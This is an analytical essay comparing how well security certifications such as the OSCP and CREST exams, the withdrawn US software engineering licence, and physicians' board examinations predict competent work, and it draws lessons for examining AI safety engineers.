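The OSCP has only nine scored steps, two on each stand-alone machine and one on each machine in the network. A candidate who misses both steps on one stand-alone machine and the last step on another scores exactly 70, the pass mark, and would fail by missing one more. The CISSP has at least 75 scored questions, so bad luck on one matters much less.

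Skill also varies with the type of target. In SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025), a practitioner who passed on the third attempt recalls doing well on the stand-alone machines the first time but struggling with the Active Directory network. An employer hiring for a particular kind of system therefore learns less from a pass than the length of the examination might suggest. The NCSC likewise warns in its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) that it has not assessed any CHECK company's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as industrial control systems, and advises buyers to verify suppliers' claims themselves.

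CREST faced the same trade-off when it redesigned its examinations in 2024. Candidates used to bring their own laptops to hotels in a limited number of places and spend three and a half hours on the hands-on test. They now take a three-hour test at a test centre, and the syllabus covers a wider range of skills. The new format is more accessible and more uniform, but it gives candidates less time for each skill.

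A day-long examination allows deeper tasks but demands more of candidates' money and time. When OffSec introduced the OSCP+, it charged newcomers $1,699 for two attempts with no course included. Course customers who had used up their attempts paid $249 for another. OffSec expects candidates to sleep and eat during the examination, and to arrange backup power and internet access. Candidates with a qualifying disability can have three more hours for the practical and another day for the report. Even so, a skilled candidate with small children may be unable to find an uninterrupted day.

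OffSec publishes neither pass rates nor the number of certificate holders, saying that "we don't want to needlessly discourage or encourage learners". That is a reasonable concern for candidates, but without pass rates, employers and other outsiders lack basic evidence about whether the examination is equally hard from one set of machines to the next.

### Leaked solutions

Planted weaknesses make an exam easy to mark, but their solutions are easy to leak. Someone following instructions can repeat an attack without understanding it and obtain the same file as a skilled tester. G5 Cyber Security's *OSCP cheating allegations a reminder to verify hacking skills when hiring* recounts how a critic using the name cyb3rsick published solutions to OSCP machines in protest at what they called widespread cheating. OffSec's *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP* summarises the critic's allegations that candidates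 were buying solutions online, that proctoring did not prevent it, and that OffSec had ignored earlier warnings.

OffSec removed the leaked machines from the examination and added others over the following days, which it described as standard procedure. Replacing machines limits the damage from leaks that the company knows about, but candidates can still use privately sold solutions until it finds out. Under OffSec's *Academic Policy*, anyone caught sharing or using solutions loses every OffSec certification and may never take another. In May 2021, OffSec added five retired examination machines to its practice network (OffSec, 2021).

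The largest known British case involved NCC Group, a security firm that enters many candidates for CREST's examinations. In August 2020 CREST learned of hundreds of files on Dropbox and GitHub. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that the leaked documents included multiple-choice questions with answers and step-by-step guidance on passing the exams. CREST considered 25 of the files problematic and held the firm "vicariously responsible" for its employees' conduct, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*.

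NCC Group (2021) accepted that a small number of employees had broken CREST's rules between about 2012 and 2014, but stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage. Vumetric's *Slap on wrist for NCC Group over CREST exam cheating scandal* (2021) reports that CREST also found no evidence that NCC Group's pass rates were higher than its competitors'. This is weak evidence that nobody benefited, because an average across many candidates could easily hide a few who had seen the answers. CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

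More worryingly, some of the leaked notes may have remained useful for at least four years if they dated from 2012 to 2014. CREST told its members that it had retired the leaked material between June 2018 and July 2020, according to Vumetric's *CREST we are investigating NCC Group certification cheat sheet scandal* (2020). CREST also accepted that its confidentiality agreements had left firms unsure what preparation they could offer, and agreed to rewrite them.

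### Candidates' use of AI tools

AI tools raise a similar problem, since a file's contents show that the attack succeeded but not whether the candidate worked it out. OffSec bans chatbots during the practical and while candidates write the report, but allows passive features such as the AI summaries in Google's search results. It argues that consulting a chatbot is like getting help from another person and also discloses confidential examination material. Candidates may use chatbots freely only in the OSEE, OffSec's examination for expert exploit developers.

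TCM Security, which also sells practical security examinations, has the opposite policy. Its *AI Tools and Certification Exams* allows candidates to use AI tools if they disclose in their reports where, why and how they used them. The company argues that professionals now use these tools every day, so a ban would make the examination less like the job. The NCSC itself based several definitions in its CHECK standard on a language model's output, according to the standard's footnotes.

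Both policies have drawbacks. OffSec can learn what candidates do without AI, but some of them will use it on the job. TCM Security's examination is closer to current work, but candidates may not use AI "as a substitute for demonstrating your own technical understanding", and no file on a target machine can show whether they broke that rule. A marker has to judge that from the report, so marking again depends on opinion, which the use of planted weaknesses had avoided.

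### What employers conclude from a pass

Employers value these credentials but don't rely on them alone. UK Government Security lists the OSCP and CHECK team membership among the recognised qualifications for testers who still need supervision on complex work. In its job advertisement *Check Team Leader*, NCC Group says the role is "not just about the qualification" and asks for someone who can choose the best approach for each client. After the OSCP leak, commentators advised employers to verify hacking skills themselves when hiring.

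The NCSC goes further by checking work after certification. CHECK companies must send it their reports on systems classified below SECRET, and it assesses random samples throughout the year. These assessments could provide the independent measure of work that a study of the CISSP would need, but the NCSC shares each company's results only with that company.

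## The American licence examination for software engineers and why it was withdrawn

Security specialists created their certifications privately and governments adopted them later, whereas the licensing of software engineers in America began with state law. Texas has restricted the title "engineer" since 1937, and *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* still defines an engineer as someone licensed to practise in the state. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted to license software engineers, which no other state had done.

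A licensed engineer in the United States is called a Professional Engineer, or PE. Candidates usually need an accredited engineering degree, four years of experience and recommendations from licensed engineers. They must also pass two examinations, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on their own discipline.

Texas had no second examination for software engineers, but it let applicants skip both examinations if they had at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. By May 2002 the state's board listed 44 licensed software engineers. The board closed this route in 2006, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers. Candidates then had to pass another discipline's examination.

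### The ACM's objections

The Texas board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, and the IEEE Computer Society, part of a large engineering association, to help write a software examination. The two societies had worked together since 1993 on turning software engineering into a profession. In May 1999 the ACM's council voted to oppose licensing as premature, and in June 2000 the ACM left their joint committee, which it thought had come too close to promoting licences.

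*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) later gave the fullest version of the argument. Knight and Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on safety-critical software, said that a licence examination needs a comprehensive, written body of knowledge, and that safety-critical software had none. Researchers had done little scientific testing of software engineering techniques, so experts would struggle to agree on which ones a competent engineer should know.

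They also objected to the fundamentals examination. Its morning paper covered chemistry, fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and the strength of materials, and a student who learned all this would have little time left for computer science. Candidates could choose an afternoon paper in their own discipline only if at least 100 accredited departments taught it, and Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited undergraduate programme in software engineering in the country.

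The ACM's council worried most that if the ACM helped to write the examination, people would believe that computer scientists knew how to make software safe. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column published early in 2000 to explain the vote, recounts that the Texas board wanted licences "to assure the public safety". An ACM panel agreed that no test could show that a person would write programs that never endangered anyone.

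No examination in any field could meet the panel's standard, since licensed structural engineers sometimes design bad buildings. The column's argument about building codes is better. A structural engineer who signs a plan can compare it with a code that records what has kept buildings standing. Software had no such code, so a licensed engineer's signature would have rested mostly on personal judgement.

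Several of Knight and Leveson's other objections concerned how licensing works in practice:

- Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company, and these employees write almost all safety-critical software. A licence would reach consultants and few others.
- Most states issue a general engineering licence and leave holders to judge which work they are competent to do.
- Examiners typically update a licence examination every three years, which is too slow for computing.
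- Disappointed candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, so the examinations had become multiple-choice. Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test skill in safety-critical software.

The last two are weaker than they look. ISC2 revises the CISSP examination every three years too, and still offers it. As for marking, engineers were still grading essays from the structural engineering examination at special workshops in 2017, according to *Squared* (2018), from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). NCEES is the non-profit organisation that writes the licence examinations for all the state boards.

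Knight and Leveson thought that most of their objections also applied to voluntary certification, and noted that practitioners had largely ignored earlier attempts to certify software professionals. The CISSP shows that a computing certification can succeed, at least in security.

### The case for licensing

Frailey (1999), who had co-chaired the two societies' first joint committee on the profession, made the case for licensing in *Licensing Software Engineers*. He accepted that a licence guarantees nothing, but pointed out that people value college degrees and years of programming experience, which don't guarantee anything either. He wrote that medical licensing does not stop every incompetent doctor but "certainly improves the odds", though he gave no figures for this.

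Frailey also expected licensing to improve the field, because writing an examination requires first defining and organising what practitioners know. Some members of the ACM's own panel shared this hope. The council thought it was too early to license people and that doing so would cause more harm than good.

American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession and so had no professional standard to breach. Knight and Leveson feared that licensing would bring expensive insurance and let juries decide what counted as good engineering. But Frailey thought an accepted standard would allow injured customers to seek redress and careful engineers to defend themselves.

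Finally, supporters argued that somebody would regulate software engineers whether computer scientists helped or not. The Texas board had first expected to treat the subject as a branch of electrical engineering, but changed its approach after appointing a committee of software specialists. The ACM's council saw the pressure to regulate as a reason to stay away. It suspected that engineering bodies, which get part of their income from licence fees, wanted control of a growing field. In Canada, two such bodies had sued a university for teaching "software engineering" outside its engineering faculty.

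### SWEBOK

The IEEE Computer Society and nine co-sponsors had already begun compiling the missing body of knowledge in the late 1990s. Their *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SWEBOK) describes the field's content and boundaries. Kaner, in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, quotes the project's view that agreement on a core body of knowledge is "a key milestone in all disciplines". Kaner, who served on the ACM task force, still thought licensing was premature and likely to do serious harm.

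Knight and Leveson complained that the guide deliberately left out the special knowledge needed for safety-critical systems, such as how to design software that must respond within a fixed time. This was a serious gap because the licence was supposed to protect the public, and the case for it rested on those systems. A guide to what most software engineers know could still support a general certification.

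The IEEE Computer Society published version 4 of the guide in 2024, with new chapters on architecture, operations and security. The licence examination had ended five years earlier, so the work of organising the field continued without the pressure Frailey expected from licensing.

### How the examination was built

The IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and the Texas board formed a consortium to press for a national examination. NCEES agreed after the consortium showed, among other things, that at least ten states would offer it. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes the job task analysis that followed. It also reports that Texas stopped licensing software engineers in 2009 to wait for the new examination, which NSPE's account does not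 mention.

In September 2010 a panel of software professionals listed 138 professional activities and 48 areas of knowledge or skill. The organisers then emailed a survey to 4,386 working addresses and received 323 completed replies, a response rate of 7.4 per cent. Respondents rated, from 0 to 4, how important each item was for a newly licensed engineer who had to protect public health, safety and welfare. Items that averaged at least 2.5 qualified. These were 108 activities and 44 areas of knowledge or skill, and a committee added four borderline items.

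Respondents also suggested what share of the examination to give each subject. The committee compared these suggestions with its own estimates before finalizing the blueprint.

| Subject | Survey average | Final weight | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 14.4% | 17% | 14 |
| Design | 15.9% | 14% | 11 |
| Construction | 13.6% | 11% | 9 |
| Testing | 13.6% | 12% | 10 |
| Maintenance | 8.1% | 8% | 6 |
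| Configuration management | 7.1% | 8% | 6 |
| Engineering processes | 9.5% | 8% | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 8.0% | 8% | 6 |
| Safety, security and privacy | 9.8% | 14% | 12 |

The committee's largest change was to raise the weight of safety, security and privacy by more than four percentage points. This brought the examination closer to the licence's purpose, but it was the committee's decision and not a result of the survey. Even after the change, only 12 of the 80 questions were on these subjects. All the questions were multiple-choice, and candidates had eight hours to answer them and could consult books.

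Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that most of the survey's addresses came from IEEE lists and that opponents of licensing may have ignored the invitation. The replies therefore show what some interested engineers considered important, but they are weaker evidence of agreement across the field, which the ACM mainly doubted existed.

### How many people took it

NCEES held the examination once a year, starting in April 2013, when six of the twelve people who took it passed. Its notice of withdrawal reported 81 candidates over the first five sittings and 19 registrations for the sixth, in April 2018. According to *NCEES Ending Software Engineering Discipline Exam*, a notice from Florida's engineering board (FBPE), the 81 were people who had requested a seat, so some may never have taken the examination.

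NCEES reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Its examination policy committee reviewed the software engineering examination in January 2018 and recommended ending it, and the board of directors agreed the next month. The last sitting was in April 2019. In Texas, where licensing of software engineers had begun, eight of the 2,029 candidates in all disciplines registered for it, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Principles and Practice of Engineering Examination by Discipline*. Four passed, three failed and one did not attend.

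Later writers often give 81 as the final total, but that figure leaves out the last two sittings. The true total is probably a little over 100. By comparison, NSPE's *Most Popular PE Exams and Pass Rates* (2018) lists 3,222 people who took the civil engineering examination in transportation for the first time in a single year.

### Why so few candidates came

Difficulty probably did not deter engineers from taking the examination. In the year to September 2017, 73 per cent of first-time software candidates passed, compared with 67 per cent in structural civil engineering and 80 per cent in industrial and systems engineering. With only 15 software candidates, the percentage is rough, but it does not suggest that the test was unreasonably hard. Engineers may still have decided from the syllabus that the examination had little to do with their work, though nobody seems to have asked them.

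Tim Miller, NCEES's director of examinations, told NSPE that few software graduates had taken the fundamentals examination, and that people who hadn't taken it were unlikely to take the second one. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, said many competent software engineers lacked the background to pass the fundamentals examination. He advised those who could pass it to take the computer engineering examination instead of the software one.

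Two comparisons suggest that this obstacle was real but not decisive. Computer engineers usually study the physics and circuits that software engineers miss, yet only 46 people took the computer engineering examination for the first time in 2016–17. Texas let experienced software engineers skip both examinations, but it licensed only 44 in nearly four years. Those applicants did not have to learn thermodynamics, though they did need long experience and the support of several licensed engineers.

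The requirement for recommendations may have been a larger obstacle than it seems. Civil engineers work with licensed colleagues who can vouch for them, but a programmer at a software company may not know any licensed engineers.

The industrial exemption explains more of the shortage of candidates. Engineers employed by a company could do the same work with or without a licence, so most had no legal reason to spend months preparing for two examinations. Miller similarly said that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards did not regulate the profession.

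However, the exemption also covers employees in other disciplines, and 2,057 people took the electrical power examination for the first time in 2016–17. Approval requirements probably explain the difference. States require a licensed engineer to approve the designs of many buildings, roads and other facilities before officials will accept them. An engineering firm therefore needs licensed staff even if most of its employees are exempt. Around 2001, about 40 per cent of civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10 per cent of electrical engineers. Software companies seldom had to submit a program to a state agency for approval, so they could operate without licensed engineers.

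Employers had little other reason to ask for the licence. Almost nobody held it, so a company that required it would have had hardly any applicants, and engineers gained little from earning a licence that no company required. The US Department of Defense created demand for the CISSP through its staffing rules, but no large customer did the same for the software engineering licence.

### What low demand can show

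Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, thinks this history is a bad sign for licensing AI developers. She blames limited interest outside Texas, broad exemptions and weak enforcement. These are good reasons to expect a similar law to fail, but none of them concerns the quality of the examination. The licence was voluntary in practice for most software engineers, and people can decline a voluntary credential that brings them no benefit even if its standard is sound.

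The case offers no evidence that the standard was sound either. Nobody compared the software built by licensed engineers with that of similar unlicensed engineers, and 100 or so candidates would have been too few for a useful study. The ACM correctly predicted that the licence would miss the people who write dangerous software. But nobody tested its deeper claim that no examination could yet identify engineers who would make software safer.

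Some supporters still want to try again. IEEE-USA's *Get Software Right*, an opinion piece written after the withdrawal, complains that the country gave software licensing almost no attention and then abandoned it. NCEES has shown no sign of returning to software licensing. Its *2025 Squared* (2026) reports that it examined 29,838 candidates for professional engineering licences in 2024–25, and the only new engineering examination it reports developing is in plumbing.

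An organisation that wants to examine AI safety engineers would face the ACM's question of whether a settled body of knowledge exists, and it would also need someone to require engineers to pass the examination. The software consortium had persuaded ten states to offer an examination, which is much easier than persuading a state to reject work that no licensed engineer has signed. Rules on who may audit an AI system could create demand for an examination, whether or not it is any good.

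## Physicians' board examinations and whether scores predict patients' outcomes

Medicine has evidence on whether doctors with higher examination scores do better work, because researchers can match the scores with the records of the patients those doctors treated. Nobody compared the programs of licensed and unlicensed software engineers, and there is no good evidence that security workers who hold the CISSP do better work than those who don't.

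A doctor needs a licence from a state medical board to practise in the United States. Getting one requires a medical degree and a pass in the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which tests general medicine in three parts called Steps. Board certification covers a single specialty, and the law does not require it. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), a private non-profit body, certifies internists, who treat adults' illnesses without surgery. *A nomogram to predict the probability of passing* explains that candidates must complete hospital training, show that they can care for patients competently, and pass ABIM's examination. Most internists have good reason to want the credential because hospitals and insurers recognise it.

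### Board scores against supervisors' ratings

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) tested whether new doctors' ABIM examination scores, or the ratings supervisors gave them at the end of training, predicted how well their patients would fare. The study covered 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who care for patients during a hospital stay, who finished training between 2016 and 2018. It included 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

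Compared with patients of doctors in the bottom quarter of examination scores, patients of doctors in the top quarter had an 8.0 per cent lower death rate in the first seven days. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 3.1 to 13.0 per cent. Their readmission rate within seven days was 9.3 per cent lower, with an interval of 5.7 to 13.0 per cent. Doctors in the top quarter also consulted specialists slightly more often, but the study found no difference in length of stay or in readmissions within 30 days.

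An 8 per cent reduction sounds large, but few patients die so soon. The average seven-day death rate was 3.5 per cent, or 35 deaths per 1,000 stays, so the reduction comes to

35 × 0.08 = 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays

or about one death in every 360 stays. The confidence interval allows anything from 1.1 to 4.6 per 1,000. By 30 days the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5 per cent, but more patients had died by then, so the absolute difference was still about 3 per 1,000. High scorers' patients therefore do not seem merely to have died a little later in the month, though the 30-day estimate is very imprecise.

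A difference of 2.8 deaths per 1,000 stays adds up to many lives across a country, but it is too small to see in one doctor's record. The hospitalists in the study averaged 66 stays each, and over that many stays the gap between a top-quarter and a bottom-quarter doctor is about a fifth of one death. Even a weak predictor is useful, because no hospital could detect that gap by watching its own staff.

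The supervisors' ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7 per cent higher seven-day death rate than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2 per cent lower to 10.6 per cent higher. The rating for medical knowledge, which should be the most similar to an examination score, didn't predict the outcomes either. These results are surprising because supervisors watch trainees treat real patients for years, while the examination takes a day.

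One explanation is that supervisors in different places use the scale differently. A committee in each training programme reports the ratings, known as Milestones, every six months. *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings* (2025) compares the average ratings of programmes in obstetrics and gynaecology with their trainees' average examination scores, and finds that some programmes rate leniently and others stringently. Some committees also give a trainee the same mark for everything. The article recommends judging each trainee against their programme's average. A trainee rated 4.0 where the average is 4.3 would then rank below one rated 3.8 where the average is 3.5. But this correction also erases any real difference between good and bad programmes.

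Gray and colleagues report adjusting for the hospital where each doctor worked, the patients, the doctor's experience and the year. None of these adjustments would correct for a lenient training programme, so the comparison may understate how well supervisors' ratings predict outcomes. Ratings have predicted outcomes better in other studies. *Program Effects* cites a national study of vascular surgeons as evidence that ratings can predict harm to patients. For that study, *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, experts chose in advance the 15 of 31 ratings most relevant to complications after one operation, the repair of a weakened main artery. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* cites a link between patients' complaints and earlier ratings of professionalism and communication, which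 a written examination barely tests. The 2024 study's researchers still considered the ratings useful for following a trainee's progress, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

A shared examination has the advantage that every candidate faces the same standard. But ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) goes too far in claiming that "you can draw a straight line" from good scores to good outcomes. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had only 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, so many low scorers must have had better results than many high scorers.

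### Licensing scores

Studies of the licensing examination have found effects of similar size. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) covered 2,525 doctors in Pennsylvania who had attended medical school abroad, and 60,958 hospital stays for heart attacks or heart failure. Each extra point on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, one part of the examination, was associated with a 0.2 per cent lower death rate in hospital (0.1 to 0.4). The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was about 20 points, so a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a death rate about 4 per cent lower.

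A decade later, *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues, 2024) included American graduates and combined the scores from all three Steps. It covered 196,881 hospital stays for five common conditions under 1,765 doctors. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 5.5 per cent lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.90 to 0.99). Stays were also 1.3 per cent shorter, which the researchers thought too small a difference to matter in practice.

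Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, found almost the same odds ratio, 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99). Since they reanalysed the same hospital data, this counts as a check on the method and adds little as a repetition. Their main contribution was to ask how much of the variation in deaths lies with doctors at all. The model's variances give the answer:

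doctors' share = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48 + 3.29) ≈ 5%

Here 0.19 is the variance between doctors, 0.48 is the variance between hospitals, and 3.29 is the variance that this kind of model assigns to individual patients. The hospitals' share is 0.48 divided by the sum of the three, or 12 per cent. Which hospital a patient enters therefore matters more than which doctor is in charge there.

In the final model, scores explain about 2 per cent of the variance between doctors in patients' log-odds of death. A one-standard-deviation difference in score changes the log-odds by 0.06, which implies a variance of 0.06², or 0.0036. The true link is probably stronger, because people who failed the examination were never licensed and so don't appear in the data. Even so, a hospital choosing between two licensed applicants would learn very little from their scores about future patients' survival.

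Exam scores are also different from board certification itself. In Abulela and colleagues' model, board-certified doctors had somewhat fewer patient deaths, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and the researchers dropped it. They did not test whether any particular pass mark separates safe doctors from unsafe ones.

### Hospitals, patients and ability

Physicians with high scores may get jobs at better hospitals, or treat patients who are less ill to begin with. Either would make their patients' outcomes look good regardless of the care they gave. The studies deal with these possibilities in different ways.

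| Study | Hospitals | Patients | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, 2024 | Compares doctors within the same hospital | Adjusts for patients' characteristics | Adjusts for years of experience |
| Norcini and colleagues, 2014 | Adjusts for hospitals' characteristics | Adjusts for severity; heart attack and heart failure only | Adjusts for doctors' characteristics; foreign graduates only |
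| Norcini and colleagues, 2024 | Adjusts for hospitals' characteristics | Adjusts for patients' characteristics; five conditions only | Adjusts for doctors' characteristics |
| Abulela and colleagues, 2025 | Gives each hospital its own baseline; adjusts for its number of patients | Adjusts for age, race, condition, other illnesses and number of stays | Adjusts for sex, foreign or American school, and number of patients |

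Comparing doctors within one hospital is the strongest of these methods, because the doctors share the same nurses, equipment and specialists. Abulela and colleagues' hospital baselines control for differences between hospitals less well than they appear to, because the model assumes that a hospital's baseline is unrelated to its doctors' scores. If high scorers tend to work at well-run hospitals, the model attributes some of the hospitals' effect on patients to the doctors' scores.

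Case mix is harder to rule out. Hospital records list diagnoses and ages, but they may omit the frailty that a doctor notices at the bedside. Hospitalists usually take whoever arrives during their shifts, so high scorers are less likely to end up with healthier patients than they would be in an ordinary practice.

No study separated what doctors learned for the examination from their general ability. A quick, careful person may score well and also treat patients well, even if the studying made no difference. This hardly matters to an employer who only wants to identify good doctors, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to make doctors take more examinations.

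### The dispute over compulsory recertification

ABIM certificates lasted for life until 1990, when the board began issuing certificates that expire after ten years. Doctors who already held lifetime certificates kept them. Everyone else had to complete a programme called Maintenance of Certification, which took effect in 2000.

In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014) used the new requirement to compare 956 internists who had certified in 1991 and had to recertify in 2001 with 974 who had certified in 1989 and did not have to. They measured how results changed for each group's Medicare patients. Comparing these changes removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, including ability, provided that both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

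The main outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. These rose from 37.9 to 61.8 a year per 1,000 patients in the group that had to recertify, and from 37.0 to 61.4 in the other group. After adjustment, the increases differed by 0.1 per 1,000 (−1.7 to 1.9). Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less in the recertifying group ($63.50 to $270.50), a saving of about 2.5 per cent.

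The research team said in an interview, *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), that the results "neither rule out nor support" an effect on quality. That is fair for quality in general, but the study does rule out a large effect on preventable admissions, because a reduction of more than 1.7 per 1,000, about 3 per cent of the later rate, would fall outside the confidence interval.

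In a smaller study in the same issue of the journal, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014) compared 71 internists whose certificates were time-limited with 34 whose certificates never expired, at four hospitals for military veterans. They found no significant difference on ten measures of care, such as cancer screening and blood pressure control, for 68,213 patients. Teirstein, commenting for NBPAS, a rival certifying board, wrote that the study "completely and simply supports our position" that recertification has no effect on the quality of care.

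The study by Hayes and colleagues is too small to rule out a difference in care between doctors with lifetime certificates and those with time-limited ones. The odds ratio for giving aspirin after a heart attack was 0.98, but its confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1.68, which is compatible with much worse or much better care. The two groups also differ in age, because everyone with a lifetime certificate had qualified before 1990. The researchers adjusted for years since certification, but they had no recently certified doctors with lifetime certificates to compare.

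Other studies compare doctors who kept up their certification with doctors who let it lapse. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* made this comparison among 1,260 internists, 20 years after they first certified. Researchers using this design cannot easily tell whether a difference between the groups comes from what the programme taught or from the kind of doctor who completes it.

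The boards had argued for periodic checks well before this evidence existed. Brennan (2004) wanted current certification to count as a measure of quality, and cited a Gallup poll in which most respondents thought doctors should be re-evaluated every few years. The poll measured support for re-evaluation, not whether it works. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013) reviewed the literature in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* and found no strong support for the assumption that patients of certified or recertified internists do better. They also noted that few holders of lifetime certificates had chosen to take part in maintenance of certification.

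In 2014 ABIM began requiring an assessment every two years in addition to the examination every ten years. *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017) describes internists in "open revolt" over the new and costly demands. *MOC Journal Club* (NBPAS, 2018), a hostile review, grants that recertification makes intuitive sense but complains that its design and the data fall short.

In 2022, ABIM introduced an alternative to the examination taken every ten years. Doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions each quarter, learn at once whether they were right, and receive a pass or fail after five years. ABIM (2025) reported on a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths within seven days per 1,000 stays than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, again a difference of about 8 per cent.

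Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* attacks this study on several grounds. The deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors started the assessment, so the assessment cannot have prevented any of them. Only volunteers took part, and the study excluded many more doctors than it included. Three of its four authors worked for ABIM. Other researchers might have adjusted the data differently and found no difference. The critic also dismisses a difference of 0.4 percentage points as "pure noise", because many other things affect whether a hospital patient dies.

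The objection about timing rules out any claim that the assessment improves care, but the scores could still indicate which doctors were already better. The objection that the result is noise is less convincing. The confidence interval, 0.5 to 7.7 deaths per 1,000, is wide but excludes zero, and the 2024 study of board scores found nearly the same relative difference. However, Gray worked on both studies, so any flaw in their shared approach would affect both results.

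The critic also reports that, compared with doctors scoring in the bottom quarter, those in the other three quarters had 4.1, 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths among their patients per 1,000. Doctors with the highest scores did about as well as those just above the bottom quarter. If that pattern is real, it supports using such a test to find weak doctors, but gives patients little reason to seek out the top scorers.

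A newer study measures doctors' use of low-value care, which they control more directly than patients' outcomes. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises results for 7,089 internists and 898,365 Medicare patients. Researchers tracked 25 tests and treatments that bring little or no benefit, such as prostate cancer blood tests for men of 75 or older. Among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the assessment, 28.6 per cent received at least one of these services, compared with 31.0 per cent in the bottom quarter. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) reports that such services cost the country an estimated $100 billion a year.

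This fits the lower costs in the 2014 comparison, since doctors who know which tests are useless should order fewer of them. But the 2026 study again compares high scorers with low scorers, so it doesn't show what happens when a board makes everyone take the test. Sensible Medicine proposes a randomised trial comparing ABIM's testing with ordinary continuing education. ABIM could run one by randomly choosing which doctors face a new requirement first. For now, there is fairly good evidence that scores identify better doctors, but only weak evidence that compulsory recertification improves doctors.

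### The records these studies needed

Effects this small require an enormous number of similar cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a study needs about this many stays in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 3.5 to 3.22 per cent, the 8 per cent reduction, requires about 65,000 patients in each group. The number needed is higher in practice because patients of the same doctor or hospital tend to have similar results. Each quarter of the doctors in the 2024 study treated roughly 114,000 patients.

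The outcomes also have to be defined the same way everywhere. Hospitals already record deaths and readmissions for reasons unrelated to examinations, and nobody disputes whether a patient died. Records of security breaches are less complete, and the AI safety field would need to build its own record of outcomes.

Researchers must also connect each outcome with one doctor's score. For the Pennsylvania studies, they used identification numbers for doctors and patients to link the American Medical Association's register of doctors, the examination results and the state's hospital records. Attributing an outcome to one doctor is still difficult because many people treat each patient. When someone died after several hospital stays, Abulela and colleagues counted only the last stay, so they attributed the death to that stay's doctor even if another doctor's mistake months earlier had caused it.

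## Functional safety engineers, and what machine learning takes away from their methods

Researchers could match doctors' examination scores with patients' deaths because enough hospital patients die to make the comparison possible. An engineer who designs shutdown systems for nuclear reactors may go a whole career without an accident, so employers cannot rank such engineers by results and rely instead on their training, experience and observed work.

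Functional safety engineers work on the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Examples of these systems include the electronics that apply a car's brakes and the signals that keep two trains apart. The field's general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and IEC 61511 to plants such as oil refineries.

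### Competence for a particular role

The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, recommended that everyone who works on a safety-related system have training, knowledge, experience and qualifications suited to their duties. According to Process Engineering's *Briefing*, competence was mandatory only for people who assessed functional safety until the second edition made it mandatory for all activities in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* explains that employers must also refresh and reassess competence, but not everyone has to be an expert in functional safety. Someone who installs a pressure transmitter, for example, only has to be competent to install it.

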